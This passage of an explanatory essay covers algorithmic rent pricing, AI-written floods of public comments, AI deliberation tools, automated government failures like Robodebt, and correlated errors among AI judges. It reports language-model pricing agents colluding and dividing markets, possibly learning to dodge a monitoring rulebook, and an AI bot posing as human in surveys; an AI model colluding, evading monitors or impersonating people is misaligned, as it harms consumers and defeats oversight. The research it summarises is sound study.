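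The law firm Taft, in *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing*, told landlords they could carry on mostly as before. That advice may be too relaxed, since the confidential data were central to the complaint. Keppo and colleagues think their result on unequal data supports the government's case. But their experiment does not directly test the settlement's remedy, because they gave one seller less information than the other, whereas the settlement limits what the software can use for all its customers.

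Renters have also settled with 41 landlords for $359.9 million, and a court gave final approval on 15 October 2026. IBTimes UK's *Paid Rent Between 2018 and 2025?* reports that about $222 million will remain after legal fees and similar deductions, before the cost of notifying renters and running the scheme. The administrators will divide it using estimated overcharges of 2 to 13 per cent, depending on the local market, or $30 to $195 a month for a tenant who paid $1,500. These estimates are for dividing the money, and no court has ruled that the landlords overcharged anyone. The landlords deny wrongdoing, and the renters' claims against RealPage itself continue. *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals* (Koenig, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a judge allowed the attorneys general of four states and Washington, D.C., to seek fines and court orders against RealPage and landlords.

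### Laws, penalties and a public rulebook for agents

Two American states passed broader rules in October 2025. New York barred landlords from using software that combines data from several owners and recommends rents. California's Assembly Bill 325, which covers every industry, prohibits companies from using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an anticompetitive agreement and from coercing others into adopting the algorithm's recommended prices. Both laws are aimed at cases like RealPage. They would probably not cover two petrol stations whose separate programs had each learned to match price cuts, because the stations use different software and have no agreement.

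The Justice Department has also warned companies not to blame their software. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a senior official in its antitrust division, who said in 2026 that a company cannot claim to take compliance seriously if nobody there understands how its pricing technology works. Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities could test programs before companies use them, for example by simulating a competitor's price cut and watching for retaliation. Such a test would have caught the Q-learning programs but might miss Lee's Gemini and Claude agents, which kept prices high while rarely retaliating.

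Another option is to make high prices less profitable. In the worked example, suppose each seller who keeps prices high can expect to pay 3 a round in damages, while an undercutter pays nothing. High prices then earn each seller 7 a round, so an undercutter gains 11 at first and loses only 3 a round afterwards. The threshold rises from 0.57 to 11/14, or about 0.79. If expected damages reached 6, high prices would earn sellers no more than a price war.

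Garra tested this idea on the DeepSeek agents. A warning in the prompt lowered prices but left some above the competitive level. With the first prompt, expected damages brought prices close to that level, and adding another active seller lowered them further. But courts have to estimate the competitive price, which researchers can calculate in a simulated market. The wide range of estimated overcharges in the RealPage settlement suggests how uncertain such estimates can be.

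*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, January 2026) tested a more elaborate system of penalties. Two language-model agents sold two products and decided how much of each to supply. Without rules, they often divided the market, each specialising in one product and facing little competition. The researchers compared this with a written ban on collusion in the agents' prompts, and with a public rulebook that software enforced. The rulebook stated what would count as evidence of coordination, which penalties would follow and how an agent could return to good standing. The software checked market results against these rules, applied the penalties and kept a permanent record.

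Severe collusion occurred in 50 per cent of 90 runs without rules and in 5.6 per cent of 90 runs with an enforced rulebook. A ban in the prompt brought no reliable improvement. These results fit Ostrom's design principles, which include monitoring and penalties. However, the rulebook penalised visible signs of market division, and the researchers also used such signs to measure collusion, so agents might have learned to avoid the signs while still coordinating in other ways. The market also had only two sellers and two products, which made it easy to monitor. Sellers who profit from collusion have no reason to adopt an enforced rulebook themselves, so a legislature or the owner of an online marketplace would have to impose it.

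## Whether public bodies can still hear and reconcile citizens

Before a legislature regulates pricing agents or anything else, it has to find out what people want. Between elections, public bodies learn this mainly from letters, hearings, petitions and formal consultations. These channels developed when a person had to write every message. A language model can now write a thousand different letters for less than the price of a stamp. Some writers fear that officials will no longer be able to tell what the public thinks. Others hope that AI will let officials hear from more people and help those who disagree find common ground.

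### What effort used to tell officials

Suppose a council plans to close a library, and writing a letter takes an hour that most residents value at $20. Being heard is worth $50 to one resident and $5 to another. Only the first writes, so the council can infer from each letter that its author cares a good deal. Economists call such a letter a "signal", an action that reveals something because it is costly. If software cuts the cost to 10 cents, both residents write, and their letters look equally heartfelt. Neither has lied, but the council can no longer infer from a letter that its author cares a good deal.

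Willingness to spend an hour writing to the council was an unfair measure of how much a resident cared. Someone with two jobs may care as much as a resident who writes, but stay silent because she values that hour at $60. When AI makes letters quick to write, she can take part. The council then hears from more people but knows less about how strongly each of them feels.

Checking identities would not make letters to public bodies as informative as they once were. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues imagine an agency that verifies every sender, so that nobody can pose as a crowd. Its officials still treat polish, good structure and volume as rough signs of how much people know and care. Once everyone has AI to write for them, those signs mislead officials even though every letter comes from a real person.

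Officials may not notice when AI writes the emails they receive from citizens. The political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent emails to about 7,000 American state legislators, some written by students and some by GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Legislators answered the GPT-3 emails only about two percentage points less often than the students' emails.

### Officials' attention as a commons

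The effort of writing also kept the number of letters down to what staff could read. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues call the result of removing this limit "congested bureaucracy". Agencies are often legally required to accept and process what people send, but their staff have limited time. Officials' attention then becomes a commons, like Hardin's pasture. Each group makes its own view more visible by sending more letters, but each extra letter leaves less time for everyone else's.

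A model by the economist Gordon Tullock illustrates the possible scale of what Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe. Two sides compete for an office's attention, which is worth $10,000 to each, and each side's share equals its share of the letters sent. If a letter costs *c* dollars, each side does best by sending 10,000 ÷ 4*c* letters, given that the other does the same. At $10 a letter, each sends 250. At 1 cent, each sends 250,000. Either way, each side spends $2,500 and gets half the attention. But an office with time for 1,000 letters can read all 500 sent at the higher price and only one in 500 of the 500,000 sent at the lower price.

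Public bodies were already receiving huge numbers of comments and requests before language models were good enough to write them. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal rules that made internet providers treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies produced 8.5 million in favour of repeal, and one college student with a simple program produced 7.7 million against it. After the 2020 election, activists sent so many requests for public records that Maricopa County, in Arizona, had to move staff from running elections to finding documents.

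Language models make floods of letters to public agencies easier to produce and harder to spot, since every letter can be different. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues expect overloaded agencies to respond with complicated forms, paid fast lanes or rules that let them ignore whole classes of message. These measures reduce the volume, but they favour organisations that can pay someone to fill in the forms.

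### The South Coast air district

Californian politicians most often cite the case of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. After nearly two years of work, its staff proposed two rules to shift sales of furnaces and water heaters from gas to electricity. The rules would have set manufacturers targets of 30 per cent electric sales by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2036, and charged them a fee on each gas appliance. Residents could still have bought gas heaters. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that the district estimated the rules would have saved about 2,500 lives, and $25 billion in health costs between 2027 and 2053.

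The board received more than 20,000 messages opposing the rules, whereas an item on its agenda usually draws fewer than ten comments. In June 2025 it rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5 and sent them back to a committee.

Nobody disputes that the messages came through CiviClick, a Washington, D.C., company that advertises an "AI-powered" platform for grassroots campaigns. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, hired CiviClick. He is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules. He did not answer a reporter's questions about who paid for the campaign.

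Whether AI wrote the messages is in dispute. The first version of the Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026) described them as AI-generated. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, then told the paper that AI had not written the letters in this campaign, although other campaigns were using the company's writing tool. He would not explain how the company had produced the messages, citing confidentiality agreements. According to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*, the district examined the language and metadata and found the messages suspicious, but did not conclude that AI had written them.

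It is also unclear how many of the named senders had agreed to take part. District staff contacted 172 of them and received five replies. Two people confirmed that they had sent a message, and three said they knew nothing about it. Clevinger suggested that the three had forgotten. Even if the five were a random sample, their replies would be consistent with anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent of the messages being unauthorised. The sample was probably not random, since people whose names were used without permission may be keener to reply than people who remember sending a message. The district called the result inconclusive.

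It was also odd that several messages came from a single CiviClick address under different people's names, and that one thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule his own agency had written. The shared address proves little, because an advocacy platform might send its supporters' letters that way. Clevinger says the company contacted more than half a million people in the region. If so, the messages would require a response rate of about 4 per cent, which is plausible for a real campaign.

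The effect on the vote is harder still to establish. Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the messages almost certainly influenced it. Klink said in a sponsored article that the platform "made the ultimate difference", but consultants have an interest in claiming victories. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, despite its title, lists other possible reasons for the result. The local US attorney had threatened to challenge any penalty on gas appliances in court, and a federal appeals court had struck down a gas ban in Berkeley in 2023. About 250 people joined the meeting to argue for or against the rules, and many of the opponents worried about costs. By Klink's count, almost 40 local governments and 100 business and community groups also opposed the rules. Two members changing sides would have reversed the result, so even a small effect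 could have been decisive, but nobody has shown that the messages had any effect on the vote.

In March 2026, state lawmakers asked California's attorney general to investigate a suspected AI astroturf campaign (CleanTechnica, *California lawmakers urge attorney general to investigate AI astroturf campaign*, 2026). In North Carolina, two county commissioners answered emails supporting a gas pipeline and learned that the constituents named on them had not sent them. SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) describes similar suspicions in Ohio. These cases are better evidence of forgery than of AI use, but forged letters mislead officials whether a person or an AI writes them.

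### What employers lost

The loss of a signal is easier to measure in a market, where researchers can see who wrote what and how each job turned out. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers bid for small projects with a short written proposal. They used a language model to score how closely each proposal fitted the job, and click data to measure how long the worker spent on the proposal.

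On a website where workers bid for jobs, before language models came into wide use, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher for tailoring raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as cutting her price by $26. Most bids lay between $30 and $250. Tailoring was useful to employers because it reflected effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would complete the job. After language models came into wide use, the proposals stopped predicting success, and employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply. Among proposals written with the website's own AI tool, the better-tailored ones had taken less effort.

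Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which proposals reveal nothing. Employers hired the ablest fifth of workers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. Wages fell by 5 per cent. Employers as a group lost almost nothing, because lower wages made up for worse hiring choices, so they would have little reason to repair the system. These results come from a model, not from observed hiring, and assume that the signal disappears completely. If public consultation works in the same way, the losers will be people with strong, well-founded objections, whose letters used to stand out.

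### A conference that asked for videos

Academic conferences face the same overload and have more freedom to respond. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 papers a year in 2025 and 2026, and its website lists 1,665 for 2027. Submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, have grown even faster, from 12,000 to 20,000 to 60,000 in three editions.

STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* attributes the policies to AI tools that let people solve important open problems without understanding them. Many of the resulting papers may well be correct, since AI now proves major theorems. The organisers worry that reviewers will not have time to discuss so many, and that speakers will not be able to answer basic questions about their own results. Even good submissions can overload reviewers, just as honest letters can overload a public body.

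Under the new rules, nobody may author more than five papers. Authors must give their names, and the organisers publish every submission. Each paper also needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author appears on screen and explains the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk alone. Both authors and reviewers may use AI.

The video restores a signal of understanding that is hard to fake, because someone who understands a proof can explain it in an afternoon, while someone who does not may need months to learn how. The cap limits how much reviewer time any one author can take up. The organisers adopted the rules partly to restrain growth, but they still received more than the 1,200 to 1,600 papers they had thought likely. Authors learn the decisions in February 2027, so it is too early to say whether the videos help reviewers choose well.

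A council could not copy all of STOC's approach. STOC can turn away people who do not make a video, but a resident whose two jobs leave little time to make one has as much right to be heard as a lobbyist who can easily do so.

### Who counts as a member of the public

California chose a legal remedy, Senate Bill 1159, which the Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) summarises as requiring comments at local government meetings to come from real people. No one voted against the bill in its final vote in either house, and the governor signed it on 30 September 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026).

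The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), excludes AI systems from terms such as "person" and "member of the public" in the state's laws on open meetings, public records and rulemaking. It also bars anyone from knowingly using AI to pretend that a human being took part. People may still use AI to help with their own comments, as long as they send no more than an ordinary person reasonably would.

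This would deal with a program that files thousands of comments by itself. It would do less about thousands of residents who each use AI to write one letter, though that is enough to overload an office and make the letters useless as a signal. It might not have covered the South Coast campaign either, because the ban on using AI to fake participation would not apply if AI did not write those letters. Other laws against impersonation might still apply.

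Opponents asked how officials would tell whether a commenter was human. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159 (Cabaldon)* (2026) quotes Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, which said that Californians may comment at local meetings under an alias, so checking who is human could expose people who want to stay anonymous. The First Amendment Coalition feared that an agency could avoid an awkward request by declaring the sender a machine. The law lets agencies use detection tools that AI companies must provide, but the committee describes those tools as checking images, audio and video, so they would be little help with an email. Supporters also exaggerated the evidence for the bill. Associations of cities and counties wrote that "many" people in the South Coast check had not known about their messages, when the number was three.

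The same analysis describes a British service called Objector, which searches planning applications for grounds to object and writes the letters. A couple in Kent designed it after spending, by their estimate, hundreds of hours fighting a plan to convert a building near their home. Developers have long employed consultants for this work, so the service brings the help available to neighbours closer to what developers have. If every neighbour uses it on every application, planning officers will face the congestion that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe.

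The South Coast district is considering a secure website for comments and a check that each sender is human. Planners who spoke to Planning Magazine suggested asking commenters for their postcode or about their stake in the issue, but warned that people stop commenting when officials demand too much information.

### A machine that drafts common ground

Even if officials hear everybody, they still have to reconcile what people say. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, published in October 2024 by Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind, tests software meant to help with this. The team named the software the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought people could reach agreement by exchanging reasons on fair terms.

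Each member of a small group writes down her opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafts many statements that might express the group's common view. A second model predicts, from what each member wrote, how she would rank the drafts. The software combines these predicted rankings as if they were votes and shows the group the highest-ranked drafts. Members rank those drafts themselves and criticise the winner. The software uses the criticisms to write new drafts, and the members choose again.

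The experiments involved 5,734 people. In one, with 439 participants, a member of each group also wrote statements as a human mediator. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. Independent readers also rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased. By the end of the process, a measure of agreement within groups had risen by about 8 percentage points on average, equivalent to four people in a hundred changing sides on an evenly divided question. Tessler and colleagues found a similar pattern in an online assembly of about 200 people chosen to mirror the British population.

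These effects are modest, and the comparison favours the machine because the human mediators were ordinary participants. A professional would ask questions, notice who was upset and suggest a new option. Members also never spoke to one another. Melanie Garson, who studies conflict resolution at University College London, objected that people had no chance to explain their feelings and so build empathy. She also worried that a minority might be too small to influence the statement even if the decision affected it most. Agreeing on a paragraph is also easier than agreeing on a budget. Five people may all endorse "a fair balance between drivers and residents" but disagree about a proposed parking charge.

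Later research raises doubts about who would take part. In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025), Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch asked 1,850 people in Germany about joining discussions run by humans or by AI. People were less willing to join the AI version and expected it to be worse, especially if they already disliked AI. A council that relied on such a tool might therefore hear mostly from people who like AI. But the survey asked about a hypothetical discussion, and people who have used a good AI mediator may think differently.

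In a later essay, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), Tessler and colleagues start from a trilemma described by the political scientist James Fishkin: public bodies struggle to achieve mass participation, equal influence and careful discussion together. A citizens' assembly gives a few hundred people equal influence and careful discussion, while an open consultation lets anyone take part. Software that can mediate thousands of small groups at once might ease the conflict, but Tessler and colleagues accept that much of the necessary research remains to be done. Mediation also depends on people submitting opinions they actually hold, and if Krier's personal agents wrote them, the software would be reconciling the agents' guesses.

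### Rewarding agreement across groups

Polis, an online tool older than today's language models, avoids long texts. Participants submit short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's. They cannot reply, which leaves little room for quarrels. The software groups people by how similarly they vote and looks for statements that appeal to every group.

To score a statement, Polis first estimates the chance that a member of each group agrees with it:

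(1 + number in the group who agree) ÷ (2 + number in the group who voted).

It then multiplies the groups' figures together. Suppose 90 participants fall into one group and 10 into another. Statement A gets 81 votes from the large group and 1 from the small one, while Statement B gets 63 and 7. A has more support overall, by 82 votes to 70, but B ranks higher because it appeals to both groups. A's score is 0.89 × 0.17, or about 0.15, and B's is 0.70 × 0.67, or about 0.46.

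Under this method, flooding a platform with fake accounts cannot manufacture an agreement, but it can still block one. If a campaign added 900 fake accounts to the large group and they all voted for A, A's score would rise only from 0.15 to about 0.16, because the small group would still reject it. If the fake accounts also voted against B, B's score would fall to about 0.04. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues consider such platforms far more resistant to flooding than open comments, but only where an agency can confirm that each participant is a real person.

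It is becoming harder to check that respondents are human. In November 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood reported on an AI program that filled in online surveys while posing as a human. It passed 99.8 per cent of the standard tests for inattentive or automated respondents. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues suggest choosing participants by lottery as a further protection. If an agency invites only people drawn from an official list, it doesn't matter how many others volunteer, but the agency reaches far fewer people.

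Taiwan used Polis in 2015 to help decide how to regulate Uber. Supporters and opponents of the company disagreed strongly at first, but both came to back statements about safety, insurance and better service, and the government used these in new rules. In early 2025, officials in Bowling Green, Kentucky, asked residents what they wanted for the city's next 25 years. Nearly 8,000 people, about a tenth of the population, took part and cast more than a million votes on some 4,000 ideas. At least 80 per cent of voters agreed on more than 2,000 of the ideas. Google's AI then summarised the results.

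Participants in Bowling Green volunteered, so the figures do not describe the whole city. It is also easy to agree on ideas without considering what they cost. Residents who all want more restaurants and better roads may disagree about which to pay for first. Neither Taiwan's government nor Bowling Green's had to do what participants asked. Polis is good at finding the parts of a dispute that people can already settle, but somebody still has to decide the rest.

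### Software that reads the comments

Public bodies also use AI to handle comments submitted through ordinary channels. In 2025 the British government announced that a tool called Consult had sorted more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures. Officials also sorted the responses by hand, and the government said the results were nearly identical. It hoped the tool would save 75,000 days of analysis a year. According to Planning Magazine, California is using AI to gather people's views on how the technology affects their jobs.

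Tools that group similar letters could reduce the advantage of flooding a consultation. If 20,000 letters make the same three points, an official can read those points once and have more time for a letter that makes a new one. Consultation should work this way in most rulemaking, because an agency has to weigh arguments and evidence rather than count votes. An engineer's evidence that a heater will not fit in a typical flat may matter more than 10,000 letters from people who dislike the rule.

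Software that summarises public comments may also leave out a letter like the engineer's. For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, Shenzhe Zhu, Bakker and colleagues (2025) collected opinions from 3,000 people on ten questions. They used a model trained on human judgements to assess summaries by 18 language models. The order in which a model read the opinions could affect its summary. The summaries also tended to under-represent minority positions, and an official who reads only the summary cannot see what it left out.

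Filtering out fake letters also blocks some genuine ones. Suppose an agency receives 1,000 genuine letters and 19,000 fake ones, and its software classifies 95 per cent of each correctly. It lets through 950 genuine letters and 950 fakes, so half of what officials read is still fake, and 50 real people have their letters rejected without knowing it. A stricter setting would remove more fakes but also more genuine letters. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues add that errors may fall unevenly, so that a biased filter rejects more genuine letters from some groups than from others. For instance, software might mistake the careful English of someone who learned it as an adult for machine-written text. An agency can limit the damage by telling people when it rejects their letters and letting them appeal to a member of staff, but handling appeals takes up some of the time that the filter was supposed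 to save.

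## Whether automated decisions make failures harder to correct

If a filter wrongly rejects a resident's letter, she loses a chance to be heard. She may lose her savings if software wrongly decides that she owes the government money, and so may thousands of other people in the same week. To correct such a failure, someone has to notice the error, and the people it harms need a way to contest it. Officials have to understand the system well enough to see that the complaints are right, and someone with the authority to stop it has to do so. In Australia and the Netherlands, this process took years.

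### Robodebt

Australian law bases income support on what a person earns in each fortnight. From 2015, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt, the Department of Human Services used software to estimate those earnings. The software took the income an employer had reported to the tax office, often for a whole year, and divided it equally among the fortnights. If a student earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half, the software would spread her $26,000 over 26 fortnights and treat her as having earned $13,000 while on benefits. Unless she could prove otherwise, she would receive a bill.

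The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found that staff had previously reviewed about 20,000 suspicious cases a year and had asked employers for details. From September 2016 the department sent out 20,000 letters a week. People had to account for earnings from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. The designers deliberately left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters, and the debt notices did not explain the calculation. By late January 2017 the department had used income averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people.

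The error was easy to notice. Government lawyers warned in late 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging people's income might not be consistent with the law, but the proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging. By January 2017 the media were widely reporting false debts. The Ombudsman investigated and accepted the government's assurances. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal cancelled some debts because averaging could not prove them. The tribunal did not publish these rulings, which made it easier for the department to correct only those cases and keep averaging everyone else's income. In August 2018 outside solicitors drafted advice that the method was unlawful, but officials never had it finalised.

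Two recipients forced the change by going to the Federal Court in 2019. The department recalculated the first woman's debt as zero, hoping to end her case. But the case also led it to consult the Solicitor-General, who advised that averaging alone could not establish a debt. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, about five years after the first legal warning. It later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion.

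Dishonesty accounts for part of the delay. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues preparing the Cabinet proposal, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It cleared four other people of corrupt conduct. Ministers had also promised to save A$1.7 billion and wanted to look tough on welfare. A government with those motives could have run an unlawful scheme by hand, but it would have needed far more staff, and staff who phoned employers would have found many of the mistakes.

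Automation made the remedy simpler. One rule had produced the debts, so a ruling against it undermined all of them at once. If thousands of officials had each made their own mistakes, someone would have had to find those mistakes file by file.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office pays parents an allowance towards childcare costs, and for years it treated small mistakes as fraud. A parent who had received €9,000 but could not show that she had paid €300 of her own share might have to repay all of it. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports that this happened to tens of thousands of parents between 2004 and 2019. With penalties, one couple's debt grew from €30,000 to €170,000, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024). Courts took more than 1,600 children away from affected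 families by one count and 3,104 by another, although the debts may not have caused every removal.

Software had a narrower role than in Australia. From 2013 the tax office used a statistical model to choose which applications to check, and for several years the model counted foreign nationality as a sign of risk. Amnesty International found that the officials who checked high-scoring applications were not told why the scores were high. The demand for full repayment came from how officials and judges read the law.

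Decisions were hard to contest because parents lost their allowance without being given reasons, as NL Times' *Parents faced 'unprecedented injustice' for years in childcare subsidy scandal* (2020) reports. Those who went to court usually lost, because the highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. In 2017 a tax office lawyer advised that the office had treated a group of parents unlawfully and should compensate them, but managers set her memo aside. A lawyer for the parents, a few journalists and two members of parliament eventually made the matter public. The government resigned in January 2021, after a parliamentary inquiry found that ministers, civil servants, parliament and judges had all played a part.

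A later parliamentary inquiry examined why the Dutch scandal had happened. Its chair, Michiel van Nispen (2024), said when presenting the report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and law"; Dutch House of Representatives, 2024), that all three branches of the state had been blind in a hardened political climate. In 2013 the public had learned that Bulgarian gangs were claiming Dutch benefits, and parties across parliament had demanded a crackdown. Neither the Dutch nor the Australian scandal involved modern AI, and political choices drove both.

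The effort to compensate parents has also gone wrong. NL Times (2026) reports that about 20,000 parents may have received money they were not entitled to. Officials assumed that their records of letters were incomplete, so they believed parents who said that no letter had arrived. The ministry says it cannot tell how many payments were wrong without reassessing every file. A government that keeps poor records may later be unable to correct its mistakes accurately.

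### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

AI can now make decisions that once required somebody to read a document. In April 2025 the National Endowment for the Humanities, an American federal agency, cancelled more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. Two officials from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, had used ChatGPT to help choose them. According to RSN's *Judge Rules DOGE's Cuts to Humanities Grants Were Unconstitutional*, the officials asked ChatGPT, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" (diversity, equity and inclusion), and told it to answer in under 120 characters.

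On 7 May 2026 a federal judge, Colleen McMahon, ruled that the grant cancellations were unconstitutional and that DOGE had no authority to make them. Her ruling treated ChatGPT as the government's "chosen instrument", so the government could not blame the software. She found no evidence that either official had meaningfully reviewed whether the chatbot's reasons made sense. Both men had little understanding of the grants and little experience of government.

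This correction took 13 months, compared with about five years for Robodebt. The difference probably had more to do with the victims than with the technology. Grant holders knew immediately that they had lost money, and they belonged to scholarly associations that could afford to sue. Robodebt's victims were scattered, and many did not know how the department had calculated their debts. Olson would have expected the scholars to organise more easily.

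ChatGPT gave a reason for each answer, whereas Robodebt's notices gave none. A written reason is useful if someone checks it, but it can also make a decision look more carefully considered than it was. The judge would still have ruled against the grant terminations if the chatbot had been more accurate, because she objected to the government selecting grants by viewpoint. Her ruling did not undo all the harm. She told the government to withdraw the termination letters, and Feldesman's *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants* (2026) adds that she barred it from spending the money on something else, but she did not order it to pay the grants immediately.

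### Whether human reviewers catch errors

Governments often promise that a person will review software's decisions. Spending ten minutes reviewing each of Robodebt's 20,000 weekly letters would have taken about 90 full-time staff. A national agency could afford that, but it would have reduced the savings and helped only if the reviewers noticed the mistakes.

Some experiments suggest that human reviewers would miss many of an automated system's errors. In a 2023 study, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct assessment about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20 per cent of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82 to about 45 per cent.

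In ordinary government work, reviewers rarely overrule software. From 2014, Polish job centres used a program to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but did so in fewer than one in a hundred cases. The program may have been nearly always right, but a clerk with a long queue also has good reason to accept its result. Ben Green examined 41 policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms and concluded in 2022 that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight required.

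Other research is more encouraging. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screen reports of child abuse see a computer-generated risk score. A technical fault made some of the scores wrong, and Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though they did not know about the fault. Staff could compare the score with the allegations and the family's records. In Dutch experiments, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found that people followed advice from an algorithm no more readily than the same advice from a human expert, so deference may be a problem with advice in general rather than with computers.

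People who are good at a task may also resist bad advice. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared forecasts on Metaculus, a website where people predict events, from before and after ChatGPT's release. After allowing for the tendency of forecasts to move towards the truth, Spiro found no detectable shift towards the predictions of AI models. But the study could easily have missed a small effect. These forecasters were also considerably more accurate than the models, and the result may not apply to a tired clerk with two minutes for each file.

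Human review works best when the reviewer has her own information about the case and enough time to use it. Requiring a signature on every decision provides neither, and it may give everyone else a reason to stop checking.

### When every checker makes the same mistake

An agency that cannot afford human reviewers might have several AI systems check one another. If five checkers are each wrong in 10 per cent of cases and their errors are independent, all five will be wrong together in 0.1⁵ of cases, or one in 100,000. If they share every error, all five will be wrong in one case in ten. If they share only a tenth of their errors, all five will be wrong in about one case in 100, a thousand times as often as if their errors were independent. Adding a sixth or seventh checker that shares those errors would hardly help.

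Correlated failure occurs when many systems go wrong at once because they share a model, data or method. Using models from different companies does not prevent it. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors.

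Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same pattern in newer models. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to judge which of two responses was better. Each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but they made the same errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Hossain and colleagues convert such overlap into an equivalent number of independent judges:

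*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*),

where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. For the three models *ρ* was 0.56, so together they provided about as much information as 1.4 independent judges.

Models can make the same errors without having learned the same flaws. Jo (2026) points out in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that two unrelated models will tend to fail together if some questions are harder than others. When Hossain and colleagues controlled for difficulty, measured by how weaker models performed, the correlation on their main set of questions barely changed. The cause matters less to an agency than the result, because a difficult case that every checker gets wrong still goes uncorrected.

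Taking a majority vote among AI models can produce worse decisions than relying on the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. When models were wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. The majority answer was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 per cent of questions, but an official looking at the votes could not have told which one. A few of the hardest questions were ambiguous or relied on documents the models had not seen, so flaws in the test caused some of the failures.

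Using a greater variety of models helps up to a point. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to six leading ones, the group became equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. However, a vote among GPT, Claude and Grok alone was more accurate than a vote among all eleven. An agency may do better to add a different kind of check, such as asking for a payslip or telephoning the employer, than to add another model that reads the same file.

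### How sharing a better algorithm can make decisions worse

Competing organisations can also end up making the same mistakes because each wants the most accurate software. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) analyses two firms that each hire one person. The firms hire in random order, and each uses either its own staff's ranking of the candidates or a more accurate ranking from software available to both. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under certain conditions, both firms will use the software even though both would do better if neither did.

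In a simple example, two firms are hiring, and there is one outstanding candidate among many ordinary ones. Each firm's staff identify her 60 per cent of the time, independently of the other firm's staff, while the software identifies her 80 per cent of the time. A firm that misses her hires an ordinary candidate.

| Who ranks the candidates | Firm A's chance of hiring her | Firm B's chance | Chance that either does |
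|---|---|---|---|
| Staff at both firms | 42% | 42% | 84% |
| Software at A, staff at B | 56% | 36% | 92% |
| Software at both firms | 40% | 40% | 80% |

If only Firm A uses the software, its chance rises from 42 to 56 per cent and Firm B's falls to 36 per cent. Firm B can then raise its chance to 40 per cent by using it too.

Each firm gains by using the software, whatever its rival does. But if both use it, each firm's chance of hiring her falls from 42 to 40 per cent, because neither takes a second look at a candidate the software has missed. As with Braess's shortcut, an improvement that helps each user can leave them all worse off.

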